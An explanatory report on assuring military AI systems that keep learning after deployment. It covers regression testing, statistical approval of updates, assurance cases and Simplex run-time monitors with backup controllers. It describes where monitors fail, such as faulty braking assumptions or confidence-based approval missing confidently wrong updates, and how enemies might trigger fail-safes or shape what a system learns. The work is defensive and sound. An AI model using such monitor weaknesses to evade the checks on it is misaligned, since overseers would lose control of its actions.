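# Run-time monitoring of military AI systems that keep learning after deployment

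## Why a military system that keeps learning needs watching in operation

Run-time monitoring means checking a machine while it operates, so that a person or other software can step in before it does harm. Engineers already use it widely in safety-critical systems. It has a further purpose in military AI because some systems can keep learning after an armed force has fielded them. Once such a system has learned something new, the tests it passed before deployment were of an earlier version.

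The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches. Its decision component, which can still learn, adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. This is partly sensible, because branches are brown, but dirt tracks and ploughed fields are brown too, and a vehicle that avoids them may be useless for its mission while appearing to work perfectly. According to the guidebook, the change might be "barely perceptible", and testers would have to judge both whether the adaptation was appropriate and how it affects the mission on other brown ground.

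A machine-learning model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which determine what output it gives for an input. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the results. In most systems, training stops before delivery and the parameters stay fixed. In *online learning*, the system keeps changing its parameters using data it meets in operation. In the vehicle's case, when the wheels spin, the learning procedure scores the outcome as poor and adjusts the parameters to make the choice that led there less likely, both for those branches and for anything the model represents as similar. If the model happens to link the scenes by colour, the vehicle will avoid that colour, following a rule that no engineer wrote and no tester approved.

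*Batch retraining* is the slower way to update a system. Engineers collect data from the field, train a new version elsewhere, test it and then install it. A retrained model could learn the same faulty rule about brown surfaces, but testers would have a chance to find it before any vehicle acted on it.

*Drift* is gradual movement away from what the testers examined. The system's behaviour can drift as small adaptations accumulate, though none of them looks alarming. Its surroundings can also drift, as when the enemy changes tactics, the seasons change, or commanders start sending the vehicle to places its designers didn't anticipate. Freezing the parameters prevents drift only in what the model has learned.

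The guidebook also warns of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning overwrites earlier skills. The same parameters serve many skills, so an adjustment that helps on today's terrain can worsen performance on other terrain. In the extreme case, according to the guidebook, online adaptation eventually replaces nearly all of the initial training. The danger grows when everyday work covers only part of what the system may face. Months of routine patrols provide no examples of rare emergencies, and every update during those months can erode the skills needed to handle them.

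Forbidding a system to learn in the field creates a risk of its own, according to the Department of Defense, because a static system responds predictably to an enemy's actions and the enemy may exploit that. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence RASAI Capability* notes that ordinary training assumes the examples are comprehensive and representative of the place where the system will work. That assumption rarely holds in defence, where operational data may be sparse, degraded or deliberately misleading, so the Centre wants systems that accept regular updates based on recent missions. Armed forces therefore have good reasons to field systems that change, whether through online learning or regular updates.

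Testing before deployment already struggles to cover systems that do not change. According to the autonomy guidebook, the possible combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, threats and teammates number in the billions to trillions. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government, holds that the normal sequence of tests cannot cover every decision an autonomous system could face. It lists the chance that the system will modify its own logic after fielding as one of the complications. Tests sample a system's behaviour, which online learning then changes. That leaves a role for a *run-time monitor*, a component that checks a system's inputs, internal states or outputs while it operates.

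### The 2018 survey and its ninth challenge

Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, three researchers at the same institute, had set out the problem some years earlier in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (2018), which summarised academic work on the subject for a US/UK technical exchange meeting on AI and autonomy. They collected problems, described the research then under way and identified what it did not cover, but ran no experiments, so the survey is best read as an agenda.

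It lists ten challenges, drawn from training materials that the Defense Department was developing at the time. The ninth is "post-fielding changes". Systems that use unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data) or other adaptive control algorithms during operations will keep changing their behaviour. Testers will therefore have to repeat earlier tests periodically (regression testing), and they will also need models that predict how learning in the field might affect the system or the team around it. Prediction is the more unusual requirement, because traditional testing deals only with the system "as it is today", while these testers would also have to consider the system "as it might become". A tester of the branch-shy vehicle, for example, would have had to foresee what it might learn from an accident.

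Online learning also weakens formal methods, one of the remedies in the survey. Developers use these techniques to show that software has some property without relying on trials, for instance that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is still rotating. Haugh and colleagues noted that any change to the system risks invalidating the proof unless the developers apply the method again. A system that learns online may change many times in a day. The other lines of research they described were adversarial testing, which deliberately searches for situations in which the system fails; cognitive instrumentation, which measures the internal states of the decision-making software; and run-time monitoring.

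The survey divides autonomy into perception, reasoning and selection. An autonomous system keeps an internal model of its surroundings. Perception feeds that model, reasoning expands and corrects it, and selection uses it to choose a course of action. If the vehicle turns away from a dirt track, it may have mistaken the soil for a heap of branches, which is a fault of perception. It may have recognised the soil but wrongly concluded that soil would trap it, which is a fault of reasoning. Or it may have got both right and still chosen the detour because it had learned to give the track too high a penalty, which is a fault of selection. An observer at the roadside would see the same turn each time, but each fault needs a different repair. According to the survey, without a way to observe the internal states, diagnosis will be "slow at best and impossible at worst".

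### From physical limits to bad decisions

The survey's passage on run-time monitoring starts from the idea that if nobody can guarantee in advance that a system will never misbehave, it should be watched in operation, with intervention when bad behaviour is imminent. Haugh and colleagues quoted the Defense Department's August 2018 roadmap for unmanned systems, which proposed this for "the most demanding adaptive and non-deterministic systems". A run-time mechanism would confine the system to allowable, predictable and recoverable behaviours. Analysis and testing would then shift to that mechanism, which is simpler than the AI it guards. Designs that pair a monitor with a backup controller follow this reasoning.

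Haugh and colleagues agreed that monitoring a system in operation might be simpler than preventing unpredictable behaviour in the first place, but they broadened what it should cover. They argued that any behaviour that design and training cannot adequately assure would need a monitor and a robust intervention ready to use. This includes physical actions that might harm people or the machine, and every case in which the system "is making a bad decision or misinterpreting its environment".

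A physical envelope is a set of limits that engineers can write down. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a companion to the manual on autonomy, gives the example of an aircraft with a range of altitudes, a range of cruising speeds and a list of permitted weather conditions. Behaviour inside the envelope generally changes smoothly, and engineers can use physics to predict where it won't, such as near the speed of sound. A monitor checks such limits by comparing a measurement with a number. Many machine-learning models have no comparable envelope, because small changes in input can cause sudden large changes in output, and regions of unacceptable performance can be scattered through the whole range of conditions. Usually no theory predicts where those regions are.

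A monitor that checks only physical limits would miss the brown-surface vehicle's fault. The vehicle's speed, tilt and distance from obstacles can all stay within limits while it takes a three-hour detour around a field. To catch the fault, a monitor would need some standard for a reasonable route, or some sign that the vehicle's assessment of brown ground had changed since its last test. The autonomy guidebook's glossary defines runtime monitoring as observing a system to determine whether it satisfies or violates "a correctness specification". A speed limit can be specified in one line, but nobody has written a specification for sound judgement about terrain. A monitor meant to catch misreadings also needs some basis for flagging the system's interpretation of its surroundings as doubtful, even though the monitor may have no better interpretation of its own.

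Haugh and colleagues conceded that detecting such cases, and handling them gracefully, "will not always be easy". They named the research still required:

- architectures that support the whole concept;
- the instrumentation a monitor needs, and control algorithms to predict and avoid specific failure modes;
- systematic identification of the conditions to monitor for;
- robustness against attacks designed to set off the fail-safe behaviour.

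The list ends with "and so forth", and they added that the fail-safe systems would themselves need verification and validation. Two of the items become harder to handle when the system learns. Engineers who list the conditions before delivery can include only the faults they have thought of, and they would not have thought of an aversion to brown. Attacks are a different problem because, if a vehicle stops whenever its monitor raises an alarm, an enemy who can trigger the alarm can stop the vehicle. With online learning, the enemy may also be able to influence what the vehicle learns.

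The passage is about a page long and, apart from the word "adaptive" in the quotation from the roadmap, does not single out systems that learn in the field. Connecting it with the ninth challenge requires a small inference, that behaviour is hard to assure when it may later change. The 2025 autonomy guidebook makes the connection explicitly. It recommends nine methods for systems that learn in operation, including testing after acceptance, cognitive instrumentation and runtime assurance, which combines a monitor with a means of intervening. It states that runtime assurance can detect and respond to anomalies in such systems, but offers no trial results to support this. It still rates defining a safety boundary in many dimensions, and checking it in real time, as a significant challenge.

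### How common online learning is

Military systems that keep learning after deployment are probably not very common, judging by the public evidence. The guidebook describes the challenges of online learning as "not yet widespread", says that they "may arise in some systems", and gives no fielded example. An industry executive named Neroda told Janes that training AI at the tactical edge, on equipment close to the fighting, was "relatively non-existent" in the systems of the day, though he expected more of it. More recently, *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) described the current class of models as unable to grow after deployment. That paper proposes an alternative, so it may be biased against existing models, but its description fits the other evidence. Secrecy limits all such evidence, and the count depends heavily on what qualifies as learning.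 Haugh and colleagues included adaptive control algorithms among systems that change after fielding, and a survey that counted every self-tuning controller might find many.

The 2026 proposal also describes the conditions under which a machine would learn in the field. Connectivity is absent or intermittent, nobody selects or balances the examples, and the machine has only the computing power it carries. The proposed design freezes the parts that perceive, reason and act at deployment, and stores new lessons in a separate memory.

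The armed forces can more readily show fast batch retraining than online learning. Burgess's *Striveworks Demonstrates Ability to Update AI Continuously at Sea* describes a demonstration for the US Navy in which a Texan software company kept target-recognition models up to date across several vessels as sea conditions changed. The company's chief executive, Jim Rebesco, said that it usually aims to have an updated model, fully tested and evaluated, within 24 hours, and mostly needs far less time. These are a supplier's claims about its own product, with no independent measurements to support them. If they hold up, they weaken the case for online learning wherever a vessel can send data out and receive a new model within a day, but not for a vehicle that has lost its radio link.

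The guidebook's wording makes it unclear how common online learning is. It introduces online learning, which it calls "dynamic learning", as the implementation of recursive self-improvement and a long-term goal of AI. Recursive self-improvement usually means something far more ambitious, a system that makes itself better at improving itself, so that each round of changes helps the next. Under the guidebook's own glossary definition, a system need only continue to learn "on dynamic inputs in real time". The procedure that adjusts the parameters can stay exactly as its designers wrote it, and the changes may not improve the system, as the vehicle example shows. A programme manager who takes the guidebook's opening sentence literally may conclude that the warnings concern a distant technology, when they apply to a system that adjusts a few parameters after performing poorly in the woods.

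Some newer systems can change even when their parameters stay fixed. In June 2026 the US Department of War (the Defense Department) launched "Agent Network", in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Such agents may keep a memory of earlier work and draw on it later. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They concluded that an agent with such a memory is not the same test article from one week to the next, even when nobody has declared a change. This is not strictly online learning, since the underlying model may be frozen, but earlier test results still go out of date. Richard and colleagues therefore conclude that part of the evidence for fielding such a system can only come from watching it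 in service.

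## Testing a system again each time it changes

Regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change, is routine for ordinary software because an engineer who changes one function can usually trace which others depend on it. Engineers cannot trace dependencies this way in a learned model, because its skills share the same parameters.

### Why an update voids earlier evidence

Most learning procedures for neural networks use some version of this rule:

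*new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss*

The loss measures how badly the model did on its latest examples. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient from the parameters therefore lowers the loss, at least for small steps, and the step size sets how far the parameters move. This update does not account for situations outside the latest examples.

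A simplified version of the vehicle that got stuck on branches shows the consequence. Suppose its model scores the difficulty of ground by adding one parameter if the ground is brown and another if it is rough. Both parameters start at 0.1, so fallen branches, which are brown and rough, score 0.2, and a smooth dirt track, which is only brown, scores 0.1. The vehicle drives around anything that scores above 0.4. After the accident, the learning procedure takes 1 as the correct score for branches, so the error is 0.8. If the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.5, each parameter rises by 0.4, to 0.5. Branches now score 1.0, as intended, but the dirt track scores 0.5, so the vehicle avoids it too, although it has had no new experience of tracks.

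Roughly the same arithmetic holds in a large network. After a small update for situation A, the output in situation B changes by about

*− step size × (gradient of the output in B · gradient of the loss in A)*

where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is zero only if the two situations depend on different parameters, or if the effects happen to cancel. Engineers can calculate it for any one B. They can't do so for every situation a vehicle might meet, and the approximation gets worse as updates accumulate.

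In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) noted that testers can treat a model that has stopped learning as a deterministic component, whereas one that continually learns may give different outputs for the same input at different times. The Department of Defense accordingly calls test results for such systems "only a snapshot". A small update probably leaves most behaviour unchanged, so old results keep some value, but testers cannot know which ones still hold until they rerun at least some of the tests.

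### One round of re-testing

Batch retraining produces a new version that needs approval, which gives testers a clear point at which to test the system again. Online learning has no such point, so testers have to choose one, such as a date, a number of updates or a warning from the run-time monitor. A change of mission should also prompt a new test, even if the parameters have stayed the same. The Department of Defense gives two examples: a surveillance aircraft that relies on satellite navigation and then has to work in a war where that signal is unavailable, and a ground vehicle designed for American roads that has to drive on the other side of the road in the United Kingdom.

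In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a 2020 study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, McAnally and colleagues suggested a tiered testing schedule like the one armed forces use to recertify human operators. Each unit would regularly run simple diagnostics to check that certain critical behaviours stayed within set limits. Less often, an expert at battalion level, probably a field service representative, would run more detailed ones. At intervals set by the programme, formally tested upgrades would make all units consistent again. Without these upgrades, vehicles that learn separately would become increasingly different, and a test of one would reveal less and less about the others.

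When a round begins, the testers copy the current parameters and hold the copy fixed so that the system doesn't change during the test. They then run the regression suite, a fixed set of earlier cases with the same pass marks as before. The suite should include rare emergencies that the system doesn't practise in everyday work. Testers also need to compare results case by case. If an update fixes 30 cases out of 1,000 and breaks 20 others, the average score rises by one percentage point even though the system now fails 20 cases it used to pass.

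Developers can sometimes run fewer tests after a change if they isolate safety-critical software, such as flight control, from the rest of the system. The Department of Defense then recommends thorough tests for changes to the critical part and limited tests for changes elsewhere. Isolation helps less with a learned component, such as a route planner. It can stop a fault in the planner from corrupting the flight controls, but they will still receive a badly chosen route as a valid command.

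A fixed test suite also misses whatever the people who assembled it overlooked. Haugh and colleagues mentioned an image-analysis system that learned to tell American from Russian military equipment by whether the picture was brightly lit. If the test pictures had the same pattern of lighting, the system would pass every time. Testers therefore have to add new cases from the field. Porter and colleagues argued that the system itself must record these cases, because two situations that a person would describe in the same words may be quite different inputs to the machine. Each recording can be used for retraining or testing, but not both, because a model's results on cases it was trained on don't show how well it handles new ones.

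Field recordings contain only what has already happened, so testers can also search for problems in simulation. Haugh and colleagues described the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, a prototype that puts the autonomous software in a virtual environment and uses optimisation to find conditions in which it performs poorly or reacts sharply to small changes. Testers then give those conditions priority in physical trials and use the results to improve the simulation. They would have to repeat the search after an update, since the updated software may have different weaknesses.

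The next step is to run the new version in real conditions without authority to act. Porter and colleagues compared this with the training of a hospital doctor, who performs low-risk tasks under supervision and, for riskier decisions, tells the supervisor what they would have done. Their military example is an autonomous fighter certified only for reconnaissance. On each flight it would also record the decisions it would have made about electronic attack. Evaluators would use those records to decide whether to grant it that role, at first with a human approving each engagement. An updated version can be tested the same way while the current version stays in control.

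Such a trial also cannot show where the silent version's decisions would have led, because they never take effect. If the silent version would have turned left at the first junction and the active version turned right, everything recorded after that junction comes from a journey the silent version would not have made. The trial can reveal a single bad choice, but it provides much weaker evidence about a long series of choices or about how an enemy would have responded.

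If the testers then reject the update, the old version stays in service and they add the cases that exposed the fault to the regression suite. If they release it, they should keep the old parameters so that they can go back to them.

### How many trials a clean record needs

Suppose a commander will accept no more than one harmful failure in 1,000 missions. If a system fails at exactly that rate, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure is 0.999 to the power *n*, which drops to 5% at 2,995 trials. After about 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, meaning that a system at or above that rate would pass the test at most 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials completed without a failure gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. If one failure occurs, testers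 need about 4,740 trials to make the same claim.

The test can also reject good systems. A system that fails on average once in 3,000 missions is three times as reliable as the commander requires, but it has about a 63% chance of at least one failure in the 3,000 trials.

Three thousand runs along one track in the same weather are closer to a single trial repeated many times than to three thousand independent trials. According to the Department of Defense, repeating identical conditions provides some data on a system's variability but does not characterise it across the conditions it could meet. The mix of conditions also affects test results, as an example from Porter and colleagues shows. Testers try a mine-detecting machine on 100 mined routes and 100 clear ones. It correctly identifies 99 of the mined routes and 95 of the clear ones, so its accuracy appears to be 97%. In the field, far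 fewer than half of all routes contain mines. If one in ten does, only 69% of the same machine's warnings are correct, and if one in a hundred does, only 17% are.

Testers have to start the count again each time the system changes, because the 3,000 clean trials were trials of the previous version. They could still use statistical methods to give the old results some weight if they had good reason to think the update changed little. But how much weight to give them depends on a judgement about the update, and the dirt-track example shows how that judgement can be wrong. If 50 vehicles each learn from their own experience, they soon become 50 different systems, and testing each to the commander's standard would take about 150,000 trials per round.

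Running that many tests is only realistic in simulation. The Department of Defense recommends mixing live equipment with simulated and computer-generated elements, and increasing the live share as a system matures. It also concedes that real environments are difficult to represent accurately. Three thousand simulated runs without a failure support a claim about the failure rate in that simulator. Applying the claim to a muddy field requires separate evidence that the simulator matches field conditions. That match may need checking again after an update, since the new version may be sensitive to details that had no effect on the old one.

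### Approving one update after another

A test that passes only 5% of harmful updates will probably let at least one through if developers submit enough of them. If they submit 20 harmful updates, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Developers would hope that far fewer of their updates are harmful. If only one in ten is, the risk falls to about 10% over 20 updates, but it rises to 63% over 200, and a system that learns online could reach that number quickly.

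Testers can limit the total risk by making each test stricter. To keep the chance that at least one of 20 harmful updates passes at 5%, testers must give each one no more than about a 0.26% chance of passing. For the commander's limit of 1 in 1,000, that requires nearly 6,000 clean trials per update, or about 120,000 in all.

These figures assume a fresh set of test cases each time, which is expensive, so developers will be tempted to reuse the old set, and that introduces another error. Suppose 20 candidate versions are all truly 90% accurate and make unrelated mistakes, and the developers score each on the same 1,000 cases. Chance alone will typically move a score about one percentage point above or below 90%, and the best of the 20 will score nearly 92% on average. The developers will release that version and report an improvement that does not exist. If they keep building on the best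 scorer and testing on the same cases, the model will gradually come to fit those cases. Porter and colleagues worried about contractors doing something similar in competitions. They wanted evaluators to use several measures, conceal the exact criteria, vary the locations and keep developers from collecting training data there. The same precautions would slow, but not stop, developers from learning what is in a regression suite, because they can infer something even from a pass or fail result.

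In *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) treated each proposed update as a new hypothesis test and studied what happens when a regulator approves many in a row. If each new version only has to be "not much worse" than the last, small losses can add up, an effect called bio-creep in drug trials. In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval policies that had no error guarantees. Policies that controlled the rate of bad approvals over the whole series limited the decline and still let most useful updates through. Their guarantees assumed a constant population and data source, which may be nearly true in a hospital but will not be true against an enemy. The case for comparing each new version with a fixed standard, as well as with its immediate predecessor, should still hold for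 military systems.

*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) also proposes an approval rule, as part of a framework for the US Navy that combines monitoring, adaptation and certification. The framework is intended to track activity on the decks of carriers and amphibious assault ships. It uses several small image-recognition networks, each with one set of parameters that stays fixed between replacements and another that keeps learning. The learning set can replace the fixed one only if it meets the safety and performance standards and a human supervisor approves, though the designers can turn off the approval requirement. The fixed set must also be failing the standards or, if the designers have chosen to maximise performance, be performing worse than the learning set.

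The last condition is useful because, with the maximising option off, a system that is working adequately stays as it is. This means fewer replacements and fewer chances of introducing a harmful one. However, Goodman and colleagues did not report how often a harmful update would satisfy their rule, which is the figure a certifying authority would most want.

Their experiments tested other parts of the design on rotated images of handwritten digits. Without adaptation, a network trained on digits rotated 0 to 10 degrees recognised all of those at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. The researchers then let a group of networks adapt as the angle changed. Retraining made no significant difference in what they called quickly changing trials, where the rotation increased by 10 degrees per time step. In the slowly changing trials, a system that retrained and rapidly replaced its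 stored data stayed accurate well outside its original range. The monitor raised an alarm when confidence fell in versions that adapted slowly or not at all.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. The researchers averaged only three runs for each set of trials. The reported range for the slower change, 5 to 20 degrees per step, overlaps with the faster one, so speed alone may not explain the difference. Images of digits are also much simpler than images of a flight deck. A more basic problem is that images arriving in service have no labels, so the system could not measure its own accuracy and had to use its confidence instead. Confidence and accuracy were correlated in the experiment, but an approval rule that relies on confidence would be least likely to catch an update that made the system confidently wrong.

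Porter and colleagues recommended that the Defense Department not pursue systems that change their decision processes in real time, at least as things stood in 2020. Such systems would need continuous testing to confirm that each change was an improvement and that the system kept its earlier abilities. They also doubted that the military would gain much from real-time learning. OpenAI's video-game agents had needed 10,000 years of play to reach a level that a person typically reaches in 10,000 hours, and a system that learns in real time cannot gain experience faster than events happen. Porter and colleagues preferred to record new experiences, check them, and retrain the whole fleet in batches.

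The case against untested change seems stronger than the argument about slow learning. The game agents learned their skill from nothing, whereas a fielded system may only need to adjust an existing skill, which can take far less experience. Slow learning also offers little protection from harm. Good tactics may take years of experience to learn, but a harmful change can happen quickly, as when the toy vehicle stopped using dirt tracks after one bad afternoon.

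### Predicting what a system might become

All of these tests examine a version of the system that already exists. Haugh and colleagues also wanted predictions of later versions, but did not explain how to make them. Testers could test the learning procedure itself by making many copies of the system, giving each a different simulated service life, and examining every copy at the end. Each trial would then be one copy's whole history of learning. By the arithmetic above, finding no harmful system among 3,000 copies would support the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 service lives end with one.

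Evidence of this kind would remain valid after the next update because it covers updates. It would no longer be valid if engineers changed the learning procedure, or if the system had experiences in the field that the simulation had left out. An enemy has good reason to create such experiences. The search for damaging histories could itself use learning, much as Haugh and colleagues suggested with a simulated environment that learns to defeat the system while the system learns to cope. They added that testers need to know the mission well enough to dismiss absurd results. For example, a weakness that appears only in heavy rain at 40 degrees below zero would not matter.

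The Navy framework includes two components for prediction. One would generate data that the system is likely to encounter and run the whole design forward on it. The other would use the results to estimate when the system might break its specification and how likely that is. Goodman and colleagues left experiments on both to future work, so their study did not test the part of the proposal closest to what the 2018 survey called for.

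Researchers have made more progress on measuring how well a system learns. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a programme called Lifelong Learning Machines on systems that learn one task after another. *Lifelong Learning Metrics* (New, Baker and colleagues, 2022) sets out the programme's measures. Evaluators alternate periods of learning with tests and compare scores across tasks. "Performance maintenance" measures whether a system still does as well on a task after learning others. If a vehicle scores 80 on dirt tracks, learns to drive in mud and then scores 72 on dirt tracks, it has lost 8 points to forgetting. "Forward transfer" measures whether learning one task helps with a later one, and "backward transfer" whether it helps or harms performance on an earlier one. Other measures compare the system with one trained on a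 single task.

These measures reveal forgetting and allow fair comparisons between learning methods. They do not put a limit on rare failures, and the scores depend on which tasks the evaluators choose and in what order. Porter and colleagues had suggested a complementary test in which developers receive a fixed amount of data, time and money to teach a system something new, and testers then measure the new skill and check the old ones. Without such limits, a developer could make a system appear to learn quickly by using far more resources than an army in the field could.

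### Frequent changes in flight

The X-62A shows how quickly a military team can change AI software when it makes the updates on the ground. The aircraft is a modified F-16 that DARPA and the US Air Force used to fly AI agents in simulated air combat. DARPA reported in April 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, starting in December 2022. In September 2023 the agents flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, but DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights.

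This was rapid batch updating, in which engineers changed the software between flights. DARPA's account does not describe an agent that kept learning in the air. The flights are good evidence that a well-staffed team can repeatedly modify software that flies a fighter and keep the aircraft safe with a pilot ready to take over, but they are weak evidence about any particular agent. Even if all 21 flights had used one unchanged version and none had gone wrong, they would show only that the failure rate was below about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. Because the software changed between flights, the evidence about the final version is even weaker. The flights' safety also depended heavily on the people and safeguards around the agents, and a vehicle operating alone would have no pilot to take over.

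### Keeping the argument up to date

After several rounds, testers will have many results from different versions, simulators and places. An assurance case organises them into an argument. Its main claim might be that the vehicle is safe to use near troops. Narrower claims support the main one, such as that the vehicle recognises people in poor light, and evidence supports each narrower claim. Whoever writes the case also has to record and answer the objections that could defeat it. Ellis and colleagues compared the approach, as used in a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, to arguing a case in court.

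The main benefit for a changing system is that the structure shows what an update has undermined. If the update affects how the vehicle recognises people, evidence from earlier recognition trials is no longer valid and every claim that rests on it needs new support, but the brake tests remain valid. A system that learns online would invalidate evidence constantly. Its developers could instead make a claim about the process, that no version enters service without passing a particular test. That claim can hold through many updates, but it needs evidence of how often the test passes a harmful version. This again raises the problem that the chance of approving at least one harmful version grows with the number of approvals.

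An assurance case can address only the hazards its authors thought of. The Department of Defense cites a review of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, in which a team of experts examined the whole control arrangement after the mandatory safety processes but before the flight tests. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The department also acknowledges that it is hard to calculate how much confidence a finished case deserves, and that cases can become unwieldy and take a lot of time to maintain. If a system changes weekly and its case takes a month to revise, the case will always describe an old version.

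Performance growth curves are a simpler way to follow a system over time. Testers count failures, losses of control or wrong decisions as operating hours accumulate, fit a curve and project it forward. A common form, borrowed from reliability engineering, is

*expected number of failures = a × hours^b*

where *a* and *b* are numbers estimated from the data. If *b* is below 1, failures are becoming less frequent. Suppose a vehicle has 20 failures in its first 100 hours and 40 by hour 400. Then *b* is 0.5 and *a* is 2, which gives a current rate of one failure every 20 hours. The curve predicts one every 40 hours by hour 1,600.

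Projecting a vehicle's future failure rate from its past curve is reasonable if engineers keep fixing faults and the vehicle keeps doing the same work in the same conditions. But the Department of Defense notes that most models used for this do not account for changes in the environment. If the vehicle moves from forest to open farmland at hour 400, its failure rate may fall sharply even though the vehicle has not improved, and testers who project the curve will predict too few failures for its return to the forest. Online learning adds to the problem because an update can make the vehicle less reliable, and the curve has no term for that.

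A curve can improve while the system becomes more dangerous. Suppose 1 mission in 100 involves an emergency. Over a year of learning on routine patrols, the vehicle's failure rate on ordinary missions falls from 5% to 3%, while its failure rate in emergencies rises from 10% to 50% because it has forgotten how to handle them. The overall rate still drops, from about 5.1% to 3.5%. Separate curves for each kind of mission would reveal the problem, but testers would have to stage enough emergencies to plot the emergency curve.

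## How a monitor and a backup controller limit a learned controller

Re-testing is expensive mainly because each new version of a learned component needs its own evidence. Engineers can avoid some of this expense by surrounding the learned component with simpler components and proving that these keep the machine safe whatever the learned component does. The proof still holds when the learned component changes.

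The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), it was first meant to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, and later to let them update control software while a system was running. A system that learns online is an extreme case of the second use, because it updates itself as it runs.

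Simplex has four parts. The *learned controller* does the everyday driving or flying. The *backup controller* does something much simpler, such as braking to a stop. A *run-time monitor* checks the command the learned controller proposes, and a *switch* sends either that command or the backup's to the brakes, motors or control surfaces. Technical papers often call the learned controller "advanced" and the backup controller "baseline".

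At each check, the monitor applies one rule:

*Allow the proposed action only if every state it could lead to before the next check lies in the recoverable set. Otherwise, use the backup controller.*

### The recoverable set

A state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as its position, speed and heading. The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the backup controller can still keep the system safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not crashed yet, but no brakes can stop it in time, so a monitor that only checked for contact with the wall would always act too late.

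Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the set by two properties. It contains no unsafe state, and if the system is in the set and the backup controller acts, the next state is in the set too. Write *R* for the set, *s* for the current state, *β(s)* for the backup's action in that state, and *f(s, a)* for the state that follows action *a*. The second property is then:

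*if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R*

Engineers call this invariance. It means that the backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely, and not only for the next second.

Each backup controller has its own recoverable set. A backup that can steer as well as brake can save a vehicle from some states where braking alone would fail, so its set is larger and the learned controller has more freedom. Designers also need somewhere safe for the backup to end up. A ground vehicle can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its backup might circle in airspace that designers know to be clear.

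Engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance and store it, so the monitor only has to look up whether a state is in the set. However, the calculation becomes intractable for machines with many state variables, and it often leaves out states that are recoverable. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup controller from the state in question and check that it reaches a small region already known to be safe. This works for more complicated machines, but the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

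The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, continually simulates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled to wings level and pulled up at 5 g. If that path, with a safety margin, meets the stored terrain profile, the system performs the manoeuvre. Here the pilot takes the place of the learned controller, and engineers cannot verify either one. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the system saved a student pilot who passed out in a turn over Arizona in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

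### A worked example

Suppose an uncrewed vehicle is driving at 15 m/s towards an obstacle. Its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s². The monitor checks the vehicle every 0.2 seconds, and between checks the learned controller could accelerate the vehicle at up to 2 m/s².

Braking from 15 m/s takes 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres. If the monitor waited until the obstacle was 22.5 metres away, however, it might be too late, because the vehicle could pass that point just after a check and speed up before the next one. The monitor has to allow for the worst that could happen in the interval:

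- The vehicle travels 15 × 0.2 + ½ × 2 × 0.2² = 3.04 metres before the next check.
- Its speed rises to 15 + 2 × 0.2 = 15.4 m/s.
- Braking from that speed takes 15.4² ÷ 10 = 23.72 metres.

The total is about 26.8 metres. At any check where the obstacle is closer than that, the monitor must hand control to the backup, unless it knows that the proposed action is milder than full acceleration. For example, if it can see that the learned controller is asking only to hold its speed, and it can rely on the vehicle to do so, 25.5 metres is enough. In general, for speed *v*, checking interval *t*, greatest acceleration *a* and braking *b*, the distance is

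*v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² ÷ 2b*

Less frequent checks require a larger threshold, which leaves the learned controller less room to operate. Reducing the rate from five checks per second to one raises the threshold from 26.8 to 44.9 metres.

If damage cuts the vehicle's braking to 3 m/s², the distance it needs to stop becomes 3.04 + 15.4² ÷ 6, or about 42.6 metres. A monitor still set for 5 m/s² will allow the vehicle to come within 26.8 metres of the obstacle. If it then orders full braking, the vehicle will hit the obstacle at 8 to 10 m/s, depending on when the last check occurred. The monitor, switch and backup controller would all have worked as designed, but the guarantee depended on the vehicle being able to brake at 5 m/s².

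### Why the guarantee can survive learning

Suppose the vehicle starts in the recoverable set. The monitor allows an action only if the next state is also in the set. If the monitor blocks the action, the backup controller acts instead, which by the definition of the set also keeps the vehicle inside it. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the vehicle never leaves the set.

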